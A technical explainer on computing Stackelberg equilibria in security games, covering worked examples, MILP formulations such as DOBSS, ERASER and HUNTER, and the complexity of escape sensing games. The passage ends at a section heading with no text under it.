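# Exact Follower Responses Inside Heuristic Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games

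## What is being computed when one side must commit first?

In a Stackelberg game, the first of two players, the *leader*, commits to a strategy and cannot take it back. The second, the *follower*, observes the commitment and then chooses the best reply. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 to describe markets in which one firm announces how much it will produce before its rival decides. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a police force that commits to a patrol schedule and an attacker who watches the patrols for a while, then plans the best attack against that schedule. Games in which one side protects targets and the other attacks or intercepts them are called *security games*. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues) lists deployed systems that schedule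 airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols.

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let x stand for the leader's strategy and y for the follower's, and let U_L(x, y) and U_F(x, y) be their payoffs. A *best response* to x is a y that gives the follower the highest U_F available against that x. There may be several, and BR(x) denotes the set of them. The leader's problem is then

max over x of U_L(x, y), with y in BR(x).

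A leader strategy that solves this problem, together with the follower's best response to it, is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Because y must be a best response to x, the leader can't just choose the pair (x, y) that gives it the highest payoff. The value of a leader strategy is therefore unknown until the follower's response has been computed.

### One patrol, three areas

*Scalability via Sparsity in Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to do by hand. Park rangers have one patrol to protect three areas, A, B and C. A poacher gains 12 from raiding A, 8 from B or 4 from C, but nothing if the patrol is there. The rangers lose whatever the poacher gains. Their strategy is a set of three probabilities, one for patrolling each area, that add up to 1.

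Suppose the leader covers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The poacher expects 12 × 0.5 = 6 from A, 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 from B and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 from C. The poacher's best response is to raid A, and the leader's payoff is −6.

The rangers can do better by moving the time they spend in C to the other two areas. Even with no patrol, C is worth only 4 to the poacher, who has better options elsewhere. A split of (0.6, 0.4, 0) makes A and B each worth 4.8 to the poacher and raises the rangers' payoff to −4.8. No other split improves on this. To keep the poacher's expected payoff at or below m in both A and B, the rangers must patrol A with probability at least 1 − m/12 and B with probability at least 1 − m/8. These minimum probabilities add up to 1 or less only if m is at least 4.8.

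Finding the best response took three multiplications. Checking the three single areas was enough because, whatever the leader's strategy, the follower has at least one best response that involves no randomising.

The poacher learns the probabilities but not where the patrol will be this morning. If he could see the patrol, the rangers would be much worse off. They could guard A and lose 8 at B, or guard B or C and lose 12 at A, so the best visible placement is worth −8. Choosing the placement at random does not help if the poacher sees the result before he acts. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes the general point that committing to a probability distribution over plans is different from randomising over which plan to commit to, and that only the first can beat the best single plan.

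In some games the leader can choose only among arrangements that the follower sees, such as a convoy's route. In *Escape Sensing Games* (Boehmer, Han and colleagues, 2024), the leader picks the order in which targets pass through a channel, and the follower sees that order before assigning sensors to intercept them. This matters a good deal for computation because orderings can't be adjusted gradually the way probabilities can, where a small change shifts the expected payoff against any fixed reply by only a small amount. The number of orderings also grows quickly, from 3,628,800 for 10 targets to about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20.

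### Whose payoffs, and who breaks the ties

The poaching example is zero-sum. A *constant-sum* game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number, is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. In both, the follower's best response is also the reply that hurts the leader most, so the leader's problem simplifies to a maximum over x of the minimum over y of U_L(x, y). In a *general-sum* game, the players may care about different things, so an attack that would badly hurt the leader may be worth little to the follower.

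Committing first can raise the leader's payoff in a general-sum game, whereas in a zero-sum game a leader who can randomise gets the same payoff as from moving at the same time as the opponent. In Conitzer's general-sum example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, leader's first, are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (3, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 0) for Down and Left, and (2, 1) for Down and Right. Up always gives the leader a higher payoff than Down, so without commitment the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing Down with probability just over one half, the follower still plays Right. The leader then gets 3 nearly half the time and 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff close to 2.5.

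At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, which complicates the example. Such ties are very common in security games, as the four-target game in the survey by Sinha and colleagues illustrates. The leader has two patrol units, each able to protect one target. The last column below is not in the survey but follows by arithmetic from the other figures.

| Target | Leader's payoff if covered / uncovered | Follower's payoff if covered / uncovered | Equilibrium coverage | Leader's expected payoff if attacked (derived) |
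|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

At this coverage, the follower's expected payoff is exactly 0 for every target, so all four attacks are best responses. The leader's payoff ranges from −0.50 to −4.67, depending on which one the follower chooses.

A *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, here by attacking target 1, while a *weak* one assumes that the follower breaks them against the leader, here by attacking target 4. Both versions maximise over x, but the strong version first takes the maximum of U_L over BR(x), and the weak version first takes the minimum. Researchers in bilevel optimisation call these versions optimistic and pessimistic.

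The usual justification for assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour is that the leader can induce that choice. If the leader moves a small amount of coverage from target 1 to the other targets, target 1 becomes the follower's only best response, and the leader's payoff can be kept arbitrarily close to −0.50. A weak equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader, may not exist. The leader can get closer and closer to −0.50, but at the limit the payoff drops to −4.67, so no strategy is best. A strong equilibrium always exists in these games, which is a large part of its appeal.

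Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that the trick works only if the leader can lower coverage on one target alone, which may be impossible when patrols must follow fixed schedules. In their example, with one patrol, four targets and four possible schedules, the leader's payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3, but the leader cannot guarantee it. Small adjustments to the equilibrium strategy guarantee only about −2/3, while a quite different strategy does better, guaranteeing close to −1/2.

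The exact equilibrium strategy can be fragile even where the leader is free to adjust. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique. Either it is pure and the follower has no tie that could hurt the leader, or it is mixed and the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. This result does not apply to constant-sum games, where every follower best response gives the leader the same payoff, so a solver may return any one of them.

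### Programs, relaxations and proofs

A *bilevel program* is an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. Here that constraint is "y in BR(x)", which divides the computation into an *inner problem*, finding the follower's best response to a fixed leader strategy, and an *outer search* for a good leader strategy.

The inner problem is trivial with three areas, but in other games the follower's plan combines many choices, such as which sensor to assign to which target or which streets to take through a city. Sinha and colleagues mention a road-network game in which the attacker has about 10^18 strategies. That is too many to try one by one, so the standard tool for such problems is an *integer linear program* (ILP), which maximises or minimises a linear objective, subject to linear constraints, over variables that must be whole numbers. Often these variables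 can only be 0 or 1, for "don't" and "do". If some variables may take fractional values, the program is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP).

A follower might be considering three raids worth 5, 4 and 3. Raids 1 and 2 need the same boat, raids 2 and 3 the same driver, and raids 1 and 3 the same radio. The follower's program is to maximise 5y₁ + 4y₂ + 3y₃ subject to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₃ ≤ 1, where each y is 1 if the follower chooses that raid and 0 otherwise.

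Letting each y take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only whole numbers, gives an easier problem called the *relaxation*, which linear programming solves quickly. Its best solution sets all three variables to one half, for a value of 6. Half a raid is meaningless, but the value is still useful. Every legitimate plan is also a candidate in the relaxation, so none can be worth more than 6.

*Branch and bound* uses such bounds to prove that a solution is optimal. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, such as y₁, and splits the problem into one case with y₁ = 1 and another with y₁ = 0. In the first case, the other two raids are impossible and the plan is worth 5. In the second, the relaxation reaches at most 4, which is less than 5, so the solver discards that case without searching it further. No cases remain, so raid 1 alone is optimal. On a larger problem, the solver keeps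 splitting while it tracks the best whole-number solution so far and a bound on the best value each open case could still yield. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes this procedure as the core of modern solvers. An *exact solve* is a computation that runs until it has proved that no better solution exists.

The proof may take a long time, because integer linear programming is *NP-hard*. A method that solved every instance in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size) would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The question of whether one exists, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) explained it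 for a general audience in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the instances people need to solve are often much easier. Clautiaux and Ljubić (2025) report in *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* that solvers now find global optima within seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade earlier. This practical progress, more than any theorem, makes it reasonable to call an exact solver hundreds of times inside a loop.

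A *heuristic* is a method that looks for good solutions and may well find the best one, but does not prove that it is optimal.

### Whose units?

The phrase "number of defenders" can be confusing because the units belong to different sides in different games. In the classical security game, the units are patrols or guards, and the leader controls them. An extra unit helps the leader or, at worst, stands idle, but it also gives the leader more plans to search. Two units on four targets have 6 possible placements, and three units on ten targets have 120. In an escape sensing game, the leader still protects the targets, but the units are sensors controlled by the follower. An extra sensor can never help the leader, and it enlarges the inner problem, which is the follower's. A running time for "ten units" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which side controls them.

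### The two-part method

When the follower's problem is an integer program and the leader has too many strategies to list, a common method combines a heuristic with an exact solver. The heuristic, which may be an evolutionary algorithm or simulated annealing (a local search that sometimes accepts a worse strategy), proposes a leader strategy x. An ILP solver then computes the follower's best response to x and proves it optimal. The leader's payoff against that response is the score of x. The heuristic uses the score to keep or reject x, then proposes another strategy, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. The solver serves as an *oracle*, a subroutine that takes one side's strategy and returns the other side's best response. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, call this method "hybrid-nested" and associate it with well-behaved inner problems. They report that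 researchers have tended to use heuristics at both levels when the inner problem is complex. Boehmer and colleagues nevertheless pair annealing with an exact solver on an NP-hard inner problem. Their game is constant-sum, so the solver's optimal value determines the leader's payoff. In a general-sum game with ties, the solver must also select the follower's best response that the tie-breaking rule prescribes.

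## When can a single integer program solve the whole game?

The two-part method computes a new best response for every leader strategy it tries. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a more direct method that suits games where the follower has only a few actions. For each follower action, it finds the best leader strategy among those to which that action is a best response, and then it keeps the best of these strategies. Each search is a linear program, so the method is called *multiple LPs*.

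Write R_ij and C_ij for the payoffs of the leader and the follower when the leader plays pure strategy i and the follower plays action j, and let x_i be the probability of i. The program for action j is

maximise Σ_i R_ij x_i
subject to Σ_i C_ij x_i ≥ Σ_i C_ih x_i for every other action h, with Σ_i x_i = 1 and every x_i ≥ 0.

Conitzer's game of Up and Down, from the previous section, needs two such programs. Left is worth x_Up to the follower and Right is worth x_Down. The program for Left requires x_Up ≥ x_Down, and the leader does best by always playing Up, for a payoff of 1. The program for Right requires x_Down ≥ x_Up, and the leader does best with an even split, for a payoff of 2.5. The second solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium because it gives the leader the higher payoff. It leaves the follower indifferent between Left and Right, which the constraint permits because it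 allows equality. Some programs may have no solution. In the rangers' game, no way of dividing one patrol makes area C the poacher's best choice, so the program for C is infeasible and can be ignored.

The running time is polynomial in the number of pure strategies on each side. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, add that the method can stay efficient with an exponentially large set of leader strategies, for example when a fast subroutine can check a proposed solution and return a violated constraint. The follower must still have few strategies, because the method solves one program for each.

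In 2011 Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, showed that the separate programs merge into one. Let z_ij be the probability that the leader plays i and the follower plays j. The merged program maximises Σ R_ij z_ij, where the z_ij add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ_i (C_ij − C_ih) z_ij ≥ 0 for every pair of actions j and h.

Dividing any column j with positive probability by its total gives a leader strategy to which j is a best response. The objective is a weighted average of the payoffs from these strategies and can't exceed the largest payoff, so some single column does at least as well as the mixture. A leader who faces one known follower with a short list of actions therefore needs no integer variables.

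### Several kinds of follower

Integer variables enter the formulation when the leader does not know which follower it will face. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the follower has one of several *types*, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. For example, a robber who fears arrest and one who does not may respond differently to the same patrol.

John Harsanyi's standard conversion turns all the types into one follower, whose actions are lists of replies, one for each type. Multiple LPs can then solve the game with one linear program per list, but with 4 actions and 14 types there are 4^14 lists, or about 268 million. The general problem is NP-hard, so some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presents DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a program that avoids writing out the lists.

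Begin with one type and a fixed x. The follower distributes a total weight of 1 over its actions, q_j on action j, to maximise its expected payoff. This is a linear program, and its dual asks for the smallest number a that is at least as large as the expected payoff of every action. Linear-programming duality guarantees that the two problems have the same value, so a is the follower's best attainable payoff, and only actions that earn exactly a can carry weight. Since some best response always involves no randomising, each q_j can be restricted to 0 or 1, with exactly one of them equal to 1. One family of constraints then expresses optimality:

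0 ≤ a − Σ_i C_ij x_i ≤ (1 − q_j) M, for every action j,

where M is a large constant. These are *big-M constraints*. The left-hand inequality prevents any action from earning more than a. If q_j is 1, the right-hand side is zero and action j must earn exactly a. If q_j is 0, the right-hand side is M, which is large enough to impose nothing.

If the leader plays Up with probability 0.7, Left is worth 0.7 to the follower and Right is worth 0.3. The constraints then require a to be at least 0.7, but choosing Right would require it to be at most 0.3, so Right is infeasible. The solver never runs a separate best-response computation because the constraints exclude any leader strategy paired with a suboptimal reply.

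The leader's objective, Σ R_ij x_i q_j, still multiplies one variable by another. DOBSS replaces each product x_i q_j with a new variable z_ij, and requires column j of z to sum to q_j and row i to sum to x_i. Because only one q_j equals 1, all the probability falls in that column, where z_ij equals x_i. The objective and constraints are now linear, so the problem is a MILP.

To handle several types, DOBSS has a separate a, q and z for each, weights each type's payoffs by its probability, and uses the same x for all of them. This is exact because a type's best reply depends only on x and its own payoffs, so the large follower's best list is the individual best replies put together. With Q actions and L types, one program with QL binary variables replaces Q^L separate programs. Those variables still have Q^L possible settings, and in the worst case branch and bound visits them all, but the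 bounds usually eliminate most of them.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a robot patrols two houses in sequence and a robber picks one house to rob. With two houses and 14 robber types, multiple LPs took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, multiple LPs could not solve games with more than five types in 30 minutes, while DOBSS solved those with 14 types within 400 seconds. By the formulas in the paper, that largest case has 56 binary variables. The running time of DOBSS still grew exponentially with the number of types, but much more slowly. DOBSS was the central algorithm in ARMOR, a scheduling system then being tested at Los Angeles International Airport.

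### Coverage instead of placements

DOBSS has a variable for every pure strategy of the leader, which is too many for most security games. For example, there are about 10^20 ways to place 35 patrol units on 70 targets. But the payoffs depend only on which target the follower attacks and whether a unit is there, so the leader can instead choose the probability c_j that a unit protects target j. For m units, the constraints are 0 ≤ c_j ≤ 1 and Σ_j c_j ≤ m.

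Let A_j(c) be the follower's expected payoff from attacking target j at this coverage, and D_j(c) the leader's. Both are linear in c_j. For one type, the compact program maximises f subject to

0 ≤ a − A_j(c) ≤ (1 − q_j) M and f ≤ D_j(c) + (1 − q_j) M, for every target j.

The new variable f is the leader's payoff. The constraint on f binds only for the attacked target, so the program has no products of variables to replace. Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced this program, ERASER, in 2009. On the four-target game in the previous section, ERASER selects target 1 and returns f = −0.50.

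To become a patrol schedule, coverage probabilities must be converted into a mixture of actual placements. Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2016) prove in *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* that when any unit can protect any target, this is possible for every coverage vector that satisfies the constraints. With n targets, a mixture of at most n + 1 placements is enough.

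That can fail when the leader's plans are subject to other constraints. Suppose two targets cost 2 each to protect and the budget is 3. Covering each with probability 0.75 would cost 3 on average, but no mix of plans can achieve it. Every plan within the budget protects at most one target, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. In such games the leader has to go back to variables for whole plans.

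### Why the choice of formulation matters

Two programs with the same solutions can have very different running times. A solver uses the relaxation to prune cases, and big-M constraints can make the relaxation very weak. In the game of Up and Down, suppose the version with f uses M = 100. If the relaxation gives Left a weight of 0.49 and Right 0.51, neither constraint restricts f much, and the bound on the leader's payoff is 52, even though no outcome of the game gives the leader more than 3.

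Casorrán and colleagues derive the smallest values of M that keep each constraint valid. For this game, these values are 2 and 0 in the constraints on f, and 1 in the constraints on a. They lower the relaxation's bound from 52 to 2.5, which is the true optimum, so the solver does not need to branch.

Larger games usually leave a gap even with the best M, so Casorrán and colleagues propose a formulation without M, called MIP-p-G for general games and MIP-p-S for security games. They multiply each best-response constraint by the binary variable it depends on, then replace the products as DOBSS does. This gives the same inequalities as Conitzer and Korzhyk's merged program, repeated for each type. But it also makes the program larger. In security games, the number of variables and constraints grows with the square of the number of targets, while ERASER's grows linearly.

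The table below covers security games. The gap is how far the relaxation's bound exceeds the true optimum, averaged over the main tests. The last column is for 300 harder instances, with 30 to 70 targets, 6 to 12 follower types, and enough leader units to protect a quarter, half or three quarters of the targets.

| Formulation | Best-response constraints | Mean gap | Hard instances solved in 30 minutes |
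|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | big-M, coverage variables only | 205% | 45% |
| DOBSS, adapted to coverage | big-M, with product variables | 29% | 56% |
| MIP-p-S | no M, with product variables | 1.7% | 95% |

The tightest formulation is not always the fastest. ERASER was fastest on about 80% of the main instances whose payoffs all fell in a narrow range, because its relaxations can be solved quickly. Its weak bounds slowed it down on the hardest games, where the solver had to examine far more cases.

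Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, strengthen the big-M constraints by other means. The usual M for an action must allow for the largest advantage that any alternative could give the leader. They replace the term (1 − q_j)M by a sum over the alternatives, in which each one's own advantage is multiplied by its own q. Suppose one alternative could be worth 10 more to the leader and another only 1 more, and the relaxation puts half its weight on the second. The old constraint leaves a slack of 5, and the new one 0.5. Such an addition is a *valid inequality*: it removes fractional solutions but no legitimate ones. (The version for the leader's payoff also appears inside a proof by Casorrán and colleagues; the 2024 work adds one for the follower's payoff and puts both to use.)

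Their test game is the one with protection costs and a budget, where coverage probabilities are not enough. They solve it by *branch-and-price*, which starts with a small set of leader plans and adds others as needed:

1. Solve the relaxation using only the plans in the current set.
2. Use its dual values to put a price on protecting each target, and look for the affordable plan with the highest total. This is a knapsack problem. A greedy rule tries it first, and an exact solver takes over if the rule finds nothing useful.
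3. Add the plan if it would improve the relaxation, and return to step 1. Otherwise, branch on the follower's binary variables.

The instances had 20, 30 or 40 targets and 2, 4 or 6 follower types. Branch-and-price solved 98% of them within an hour with the new inequalities, and about 90% without. With the inequalities, it solved nine tenths of the instances in under 450 seconds each, while the older formulation needed up to 2,480 seconds. Among instances solved within the limit, the new formulation took 18.7% of the older one's time and generated about half as many plans. *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* (2025), a later version of the work, also reports a reduction to less than a fifth of the time. Most of the gain came from the better bounds. Adding several plans per round slowed the solver down, and smoothing the dual values between rounds,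 a common technique, made no significant difference.

Only the leader's problem in this game is difficult. The leader may have billions of plans within budget, but the follower only picks one of 40 targets.

### HUNTER: an exact search over replies

A solver written for these games can use more of their structure than a general MILP solver does. Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, present HUNTER, which searches a tree where each level fixes the reply of one more follower type. Fixing a reply restricts the leader to strategies that make that reply optimal for that type.

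At each node, HUNTER solves a linear program that gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff. The game against a single type is a linear program, so HUNTER combines the exact linear descriptions for each type through the shared leader strategy. The resulting bound can be too high because the relaxation may average over different replies for different types. The solution also contains a feasible leader strategy, and the leader's payoff when every type best responds to it is a lower bound on the optimum. The search always expands the node with the highest upper bound and discards any node whose upper bound is no better than the best lower bound so far.

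Yin and Tambe work through an example with two targets, one leader unit and two follower types, which appear with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. At the root, the upper bound is 0.560 and the proposed strategy covers the targets with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Against the followers' true best responses, this strategy gives the leader 0.506. HUNTER then branches on the rarer type. If that type attacks target 1, the leader can get at most 0.5, so HUNTER discards the branch. If it attacks target 2, the upper bound is 0.506, which the leader has already achieved, so the search ends with the strategy proven optimal.

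HUNTER limits the computation needed for the bounds in two further ways. It splits the linear program into one small problem per type (a technique called Benders decomposition), and it passes the constraints it generates at one node down to that node's children. It also branches on the type whose reply is most undecided in the relaxation.

In games with five actions per player, HUNTER solved instances with 50 types in 17.7 seconds on average, while DOBSS could not solve any within an hour. With 200 types, HUNTER took about 19 minutes and explored about 5,300 nodes in a tree with 5^200 leaves. It can also stop early and guarantee that its solution is within a given distance of the optimum. With 100 types, it took under 30 seconds to come within 5 of the optimum, which averaged about 60, and 178 seconds to finish.

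HUNTER and the two-part method both propose leader strategies and score them against exact best responses. Unlike HUNTER, the two-part method has no upper bound on the value of the strategies it has not tried, so it can't prove that its best strategy so far is optimal.

### Attackers who hit several targets

All the security games above assume an attack on one target. If the follower may attack l targets at once, its actions are sets of targets, and the list soon becomes long. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, avoid the list by using the fact that the follower's payoffs from different targets simply add up. Its best response is then the l targets with the highest expected payoffs, and a single threshold t separates these from the rest. With h_j equal to 1 if the follower attacks target j and u_j its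 expected payoff there, the constraints are

u_j ≥ t − M(1 − h_j) and u_j ≤ t + M h_j, for every target j, with Σ_j h_j = l.

Every attacked target is worth at least t, and every other target at most t. The program covers several attacker types and values of l together. It also requires the follower's reply for each l to contain its reply for l − 1, since a stronger attacker of the same type only adds targets.

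Chen and colleagues compare this MILP with solving one linear program for every combination of replies. With nine targets, three types and attacks on up to two targets, there are 373,248 combinations. Enumeration took 596 seconds on average, while the MILP took 0.414 seconds. On the smallest game, with three targets and two types, enumeration was faster, taking 0.063 seconds compared with 0.240 for the MILP.

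### The condition behind all of these methods

Each of these programs contains a compact proof that the follower's reply is optimal. For a short list of actions, the proof is one inequality per action. For attacks on several targets, it is the threshold. If the follower's problem is a linear program with too many solutions to list, duality still provides a proof, because a follower plan and a dual solution of equal value must both be optimal. Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, describe a more general version for convex follower problems that meet a technical regularity condition. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities, can then replace the follower's problem exactly, with ties broken in the leader's favour.

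This argument fails when the follower's problem has whole-number variables. In the previous section's example of the three raids, the dual assigns the shared items values of 3 for the boat, 1 for the driver and 2 for the radio. The total is 6, the same as the relaxation's value, but the best real plan is worth only 5. A program that required the follower's value to equal the dual value would therefore rule out every real plan.

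With three raids, the leader can still use the list, which has only four entries: the three raids and staying at home. If the follower has 10^18 routes through a road network, the program would need 10^18 inequalities, unless an oracle can supply the few that matter during the computation. A threshold also doesn't help when one choice rules out another. In an escape sensing game, a sensor has to recharge after it intercepts a target, so it may be unavailable for the next. The follower therefore can't rank the targets one by one and take the best.

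## Why is the game so much harder when the follower's reply is itself a puzzle?

An escape sensing game models a convoy that must pass through waters where pirates are waiting. Boehmer and colleagues use the example of United Nations ships carrying peacekeeping supplies. The UN has already given the ships whatever protection it has, so it can only choose the order in which they sail. The pirates see the order and decide which boat goes after which ship. A boat has to follow a ship for a while to judge its speed, crew and weapons, and it can't go after another in the meantime.

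The leader has n *targets*, and target i is worth v_i. The follower has k *sensors*. In the *sensing matrix* D, the entry D_ij is 1 if sensor j can sense target i and 0 otherwise. All sensors have the same *recharging time* τ, and both players know all of this.

The leader's strategy is an ordering σ, which gives target i the position σ(i). The targets pass the sensors one after another in that order. The follower's strategy is a *sensing plan* ψ, which assigns a set of targets to each sensor, and no target to more than one sensor. The plan is *valid* if

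D_ij = 1 for every target i assigned to sensor j, and |σ(i) − σ(h)| > τ for any two targets i and h assigned to the same sensor.

The leader keeps the targets that no sensor senses. If v(ψ) is their total value, the leader's problem is

max over σ of min over ψ valid for σ of v(ψ).

Suppose there are four targets, worth 5, 4, 3 and 2, and one sensor that can sense them all, with τ = 2. The sensor can take two targets only if they are at least three positions apart, so the follower can take any single target, or the first and last together. If the leader sends the targets in order of value, the follower takes the 5 and the 2, and the leader keeps 7. If the leader sends them in the order 3, 5, 4, 2, the first and last are together worth 5, the same as the best single target, and the leader keeps 9. No order lets the leader keep more, because the follower can always take the target worth 5.

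In the classical security game, the leader's coverage changes what each attack is worth, but the follower can still attack any target. In an escape sensing game, the leader's ordering changes which plans are possible without changing the values. The follower must therefore move after the leader, because a plan's validity depends on the order the leader chooses.

### Why the follower's problem is hard

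Boehmer and colleagues prove that the follower's problem is NP-complete, even if all targets are worth the same and the only question is whether the follower can sense them all. They show that a fast method for this question would also solve *hitting set*, the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether some group of t people includes a member of every committee on a given list.

Take four people and t = 2. The construction has one sensor for each person, with τ = 9, and each committee becomes a round of 12 targets:

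- Positions 1 and 2 hold targets that all four sensors can sense.
- Position 7 holds a target that only the committee's members can sense.
- Position 8 holds another target that all four can sense.
- The other eight positions hold padding. Each padding target has an extra sensor of its own.

Each round has four targets for the four sensors, too close together for any sensor to take two, so sensing every target requires each sensor to take exactly one per round. A sensor that takes position 7 is not ready until position 5 of the next round, and one that takes position 8 is not ready until position 6. By then both have missed positions 1 and 2, so they must take 7 or 8 again. The same two sensors cover positions 7 and 8 in every round. Between them they sense every committee's target, which is possible only if the two people include a member of every committee.

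The difficulty comes from recharging, which links a choice in one round to the choices in all later rounds. The proof also requires τ to grow with the number of people. If τ is fixed, a dynamic program finds a best response in polynomial time by building the plan target by target and storing only the most recent assignments.

### Why the leader's problem is hard even when the follower's is easy

The leader's problem isn't necessarily hard just because the follower's reply can be hard to compute. The orderings in the hitting-set proof are contrived, and the reply to the leader's best ordering might be easy to compute. Boehmer and colleagues therefore prove separately that the leader's problem is NP-hard, using games with τ = 3 in which a best response takes only linear time to compute.

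This proof starts from *independent set*, the problem of choosing as many points in a network as possible with no link between any two of them. It uses networks where every point has exactly three links and no three points form a triangle. Each point becomes a target worth 1. Six sensors can sense the target, three that belong to the point and one for each of its links.

The leader can get this target through only if all six sensors have something better to do nearby. With τ = 3, "nearby" means within three positions. There are exactly six such places, three in front and three behind, and each must hold bait for a different sensor. Each piece of bait is a target worth 3. Three pieces belong to the point alone. The other three belong to its links, and each link has only one piece, which the two points at its ends must share. If the leader uses it to save one point, it can't save the other.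 (An extra target and sensor for each link stop the leader from placing the bait midway between the two points and saving both.)

The targets that get through therefore correspond to an independent set, meaning a set of points with no links between them, and the most the leader can keep is the size of the largest such set. The follower's reply is always easy to compute, so the hardness comes entirely from arranging the targets.

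### Is the leader's problem even in NP?

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the follower, the evidence is a valid plan. The leader's question is whether some ordering keeps a value of at least W. The ordering alone is not enough evidence, because a checker would also have to establish that no valid plan leaves the leader with less than W, which is as hard as the follower's problem.

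The leader's question has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a simple condition holds?", which places it in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Boehmer and colleagues suspected that the problem is not in NP but left the question open, and no later paper seems to have settled it. Their results imply, though they do not say so, that the problem is in NP for any fixed recharging time τ, because the dynamic program can then check an ordering in polynomial time. If the general problem is not in NP, it must be because of games with long recharging times.

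Jeroslow proved in 1985 that integer bilevel programs are Σ₂ᵖ-complete (as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ) when all variables are binary. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) proved the same for integer variables of any size in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*. Both results hold even when the two players' interests are exactly opposed, as they are in an escape sensing game.

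Sugishita and Carvalho also examined what happens when one side's problem is small. With a fixed number of follower variables, the bilevel problem becomes NP-complete. More generally, it is in NP whenever the follower's problem has a structure that is easy to recognise and guarantees a polynomial-time solution. But the bilevel problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the leader controls only one integer variable, because the binary digits of one large number can encode a long list of yes-or-no choices.

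*Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) explains that even an oracle for NP-complete problems would not give a polynomial-time method for a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem, unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class, which theorists consider very unlikely. The method might have to call the oracle exponentially many times. The same limit applies to the ILP solver in the two-part method. It scores each leader strategy correctly, but in general it does not keep the number of strategies to score small.

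The same assumption rules out a compact single-level program. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026) notes that a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem cannot be reformulated as a polynomial-size MILP unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) gives this as a reason why integer programming solvers, which are very successful on NP-complete problems, do much less well on bilevel ones.

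### The game as a bilevel program

Boehmer and colleagues write the escape sensing game as a bilevel program with three families of variables. For each target i, the leader chooses a position z_i, a whole number from 1 to n. A binary variable l_ih indicates whether target i is more than τ positions ahead of target h. The follower chooses binary variables x_ij, where x_ij = 1 means sensor j senses target i. An additional column, k + 1, stands for "no sensor".

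The outer problem is

maximise Σ_i v_i x_i,k+1
subject to z_i ≠ z_h and τ + 1 − M(1 − l_ih) ≤ z_h − z_i ≤ τ + M l_ih, for any two targets i and h,

where x must solve the inner problem

minimise Σ_i v_i x_i,k+1
subject to Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every target i, x_ij ≤ D_ij for every sensor j, and
x_ij + x_hj ≤ 1 + l_ih + l_hi for every sensor j and any two targets i and h.

If l_ih is 1, the left-hand inequality puts target i more than τ positions ahead. If l_ih is 0, the right-hand one forbids this. The last inner constraint then lets a sensor take both targets only if one is far enough ahead of the other. The constant M must be at least n + τ. (The published version has n instead, which is too small. It would forbid any target from being n − 1 places ahead of another, as the first target always is of the last.)

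With seven targets and three sensors, there are 42 separation variables l and 28 assignment variables x. An ordinary integer program of this size would be small.

### Why the two levels do not merge

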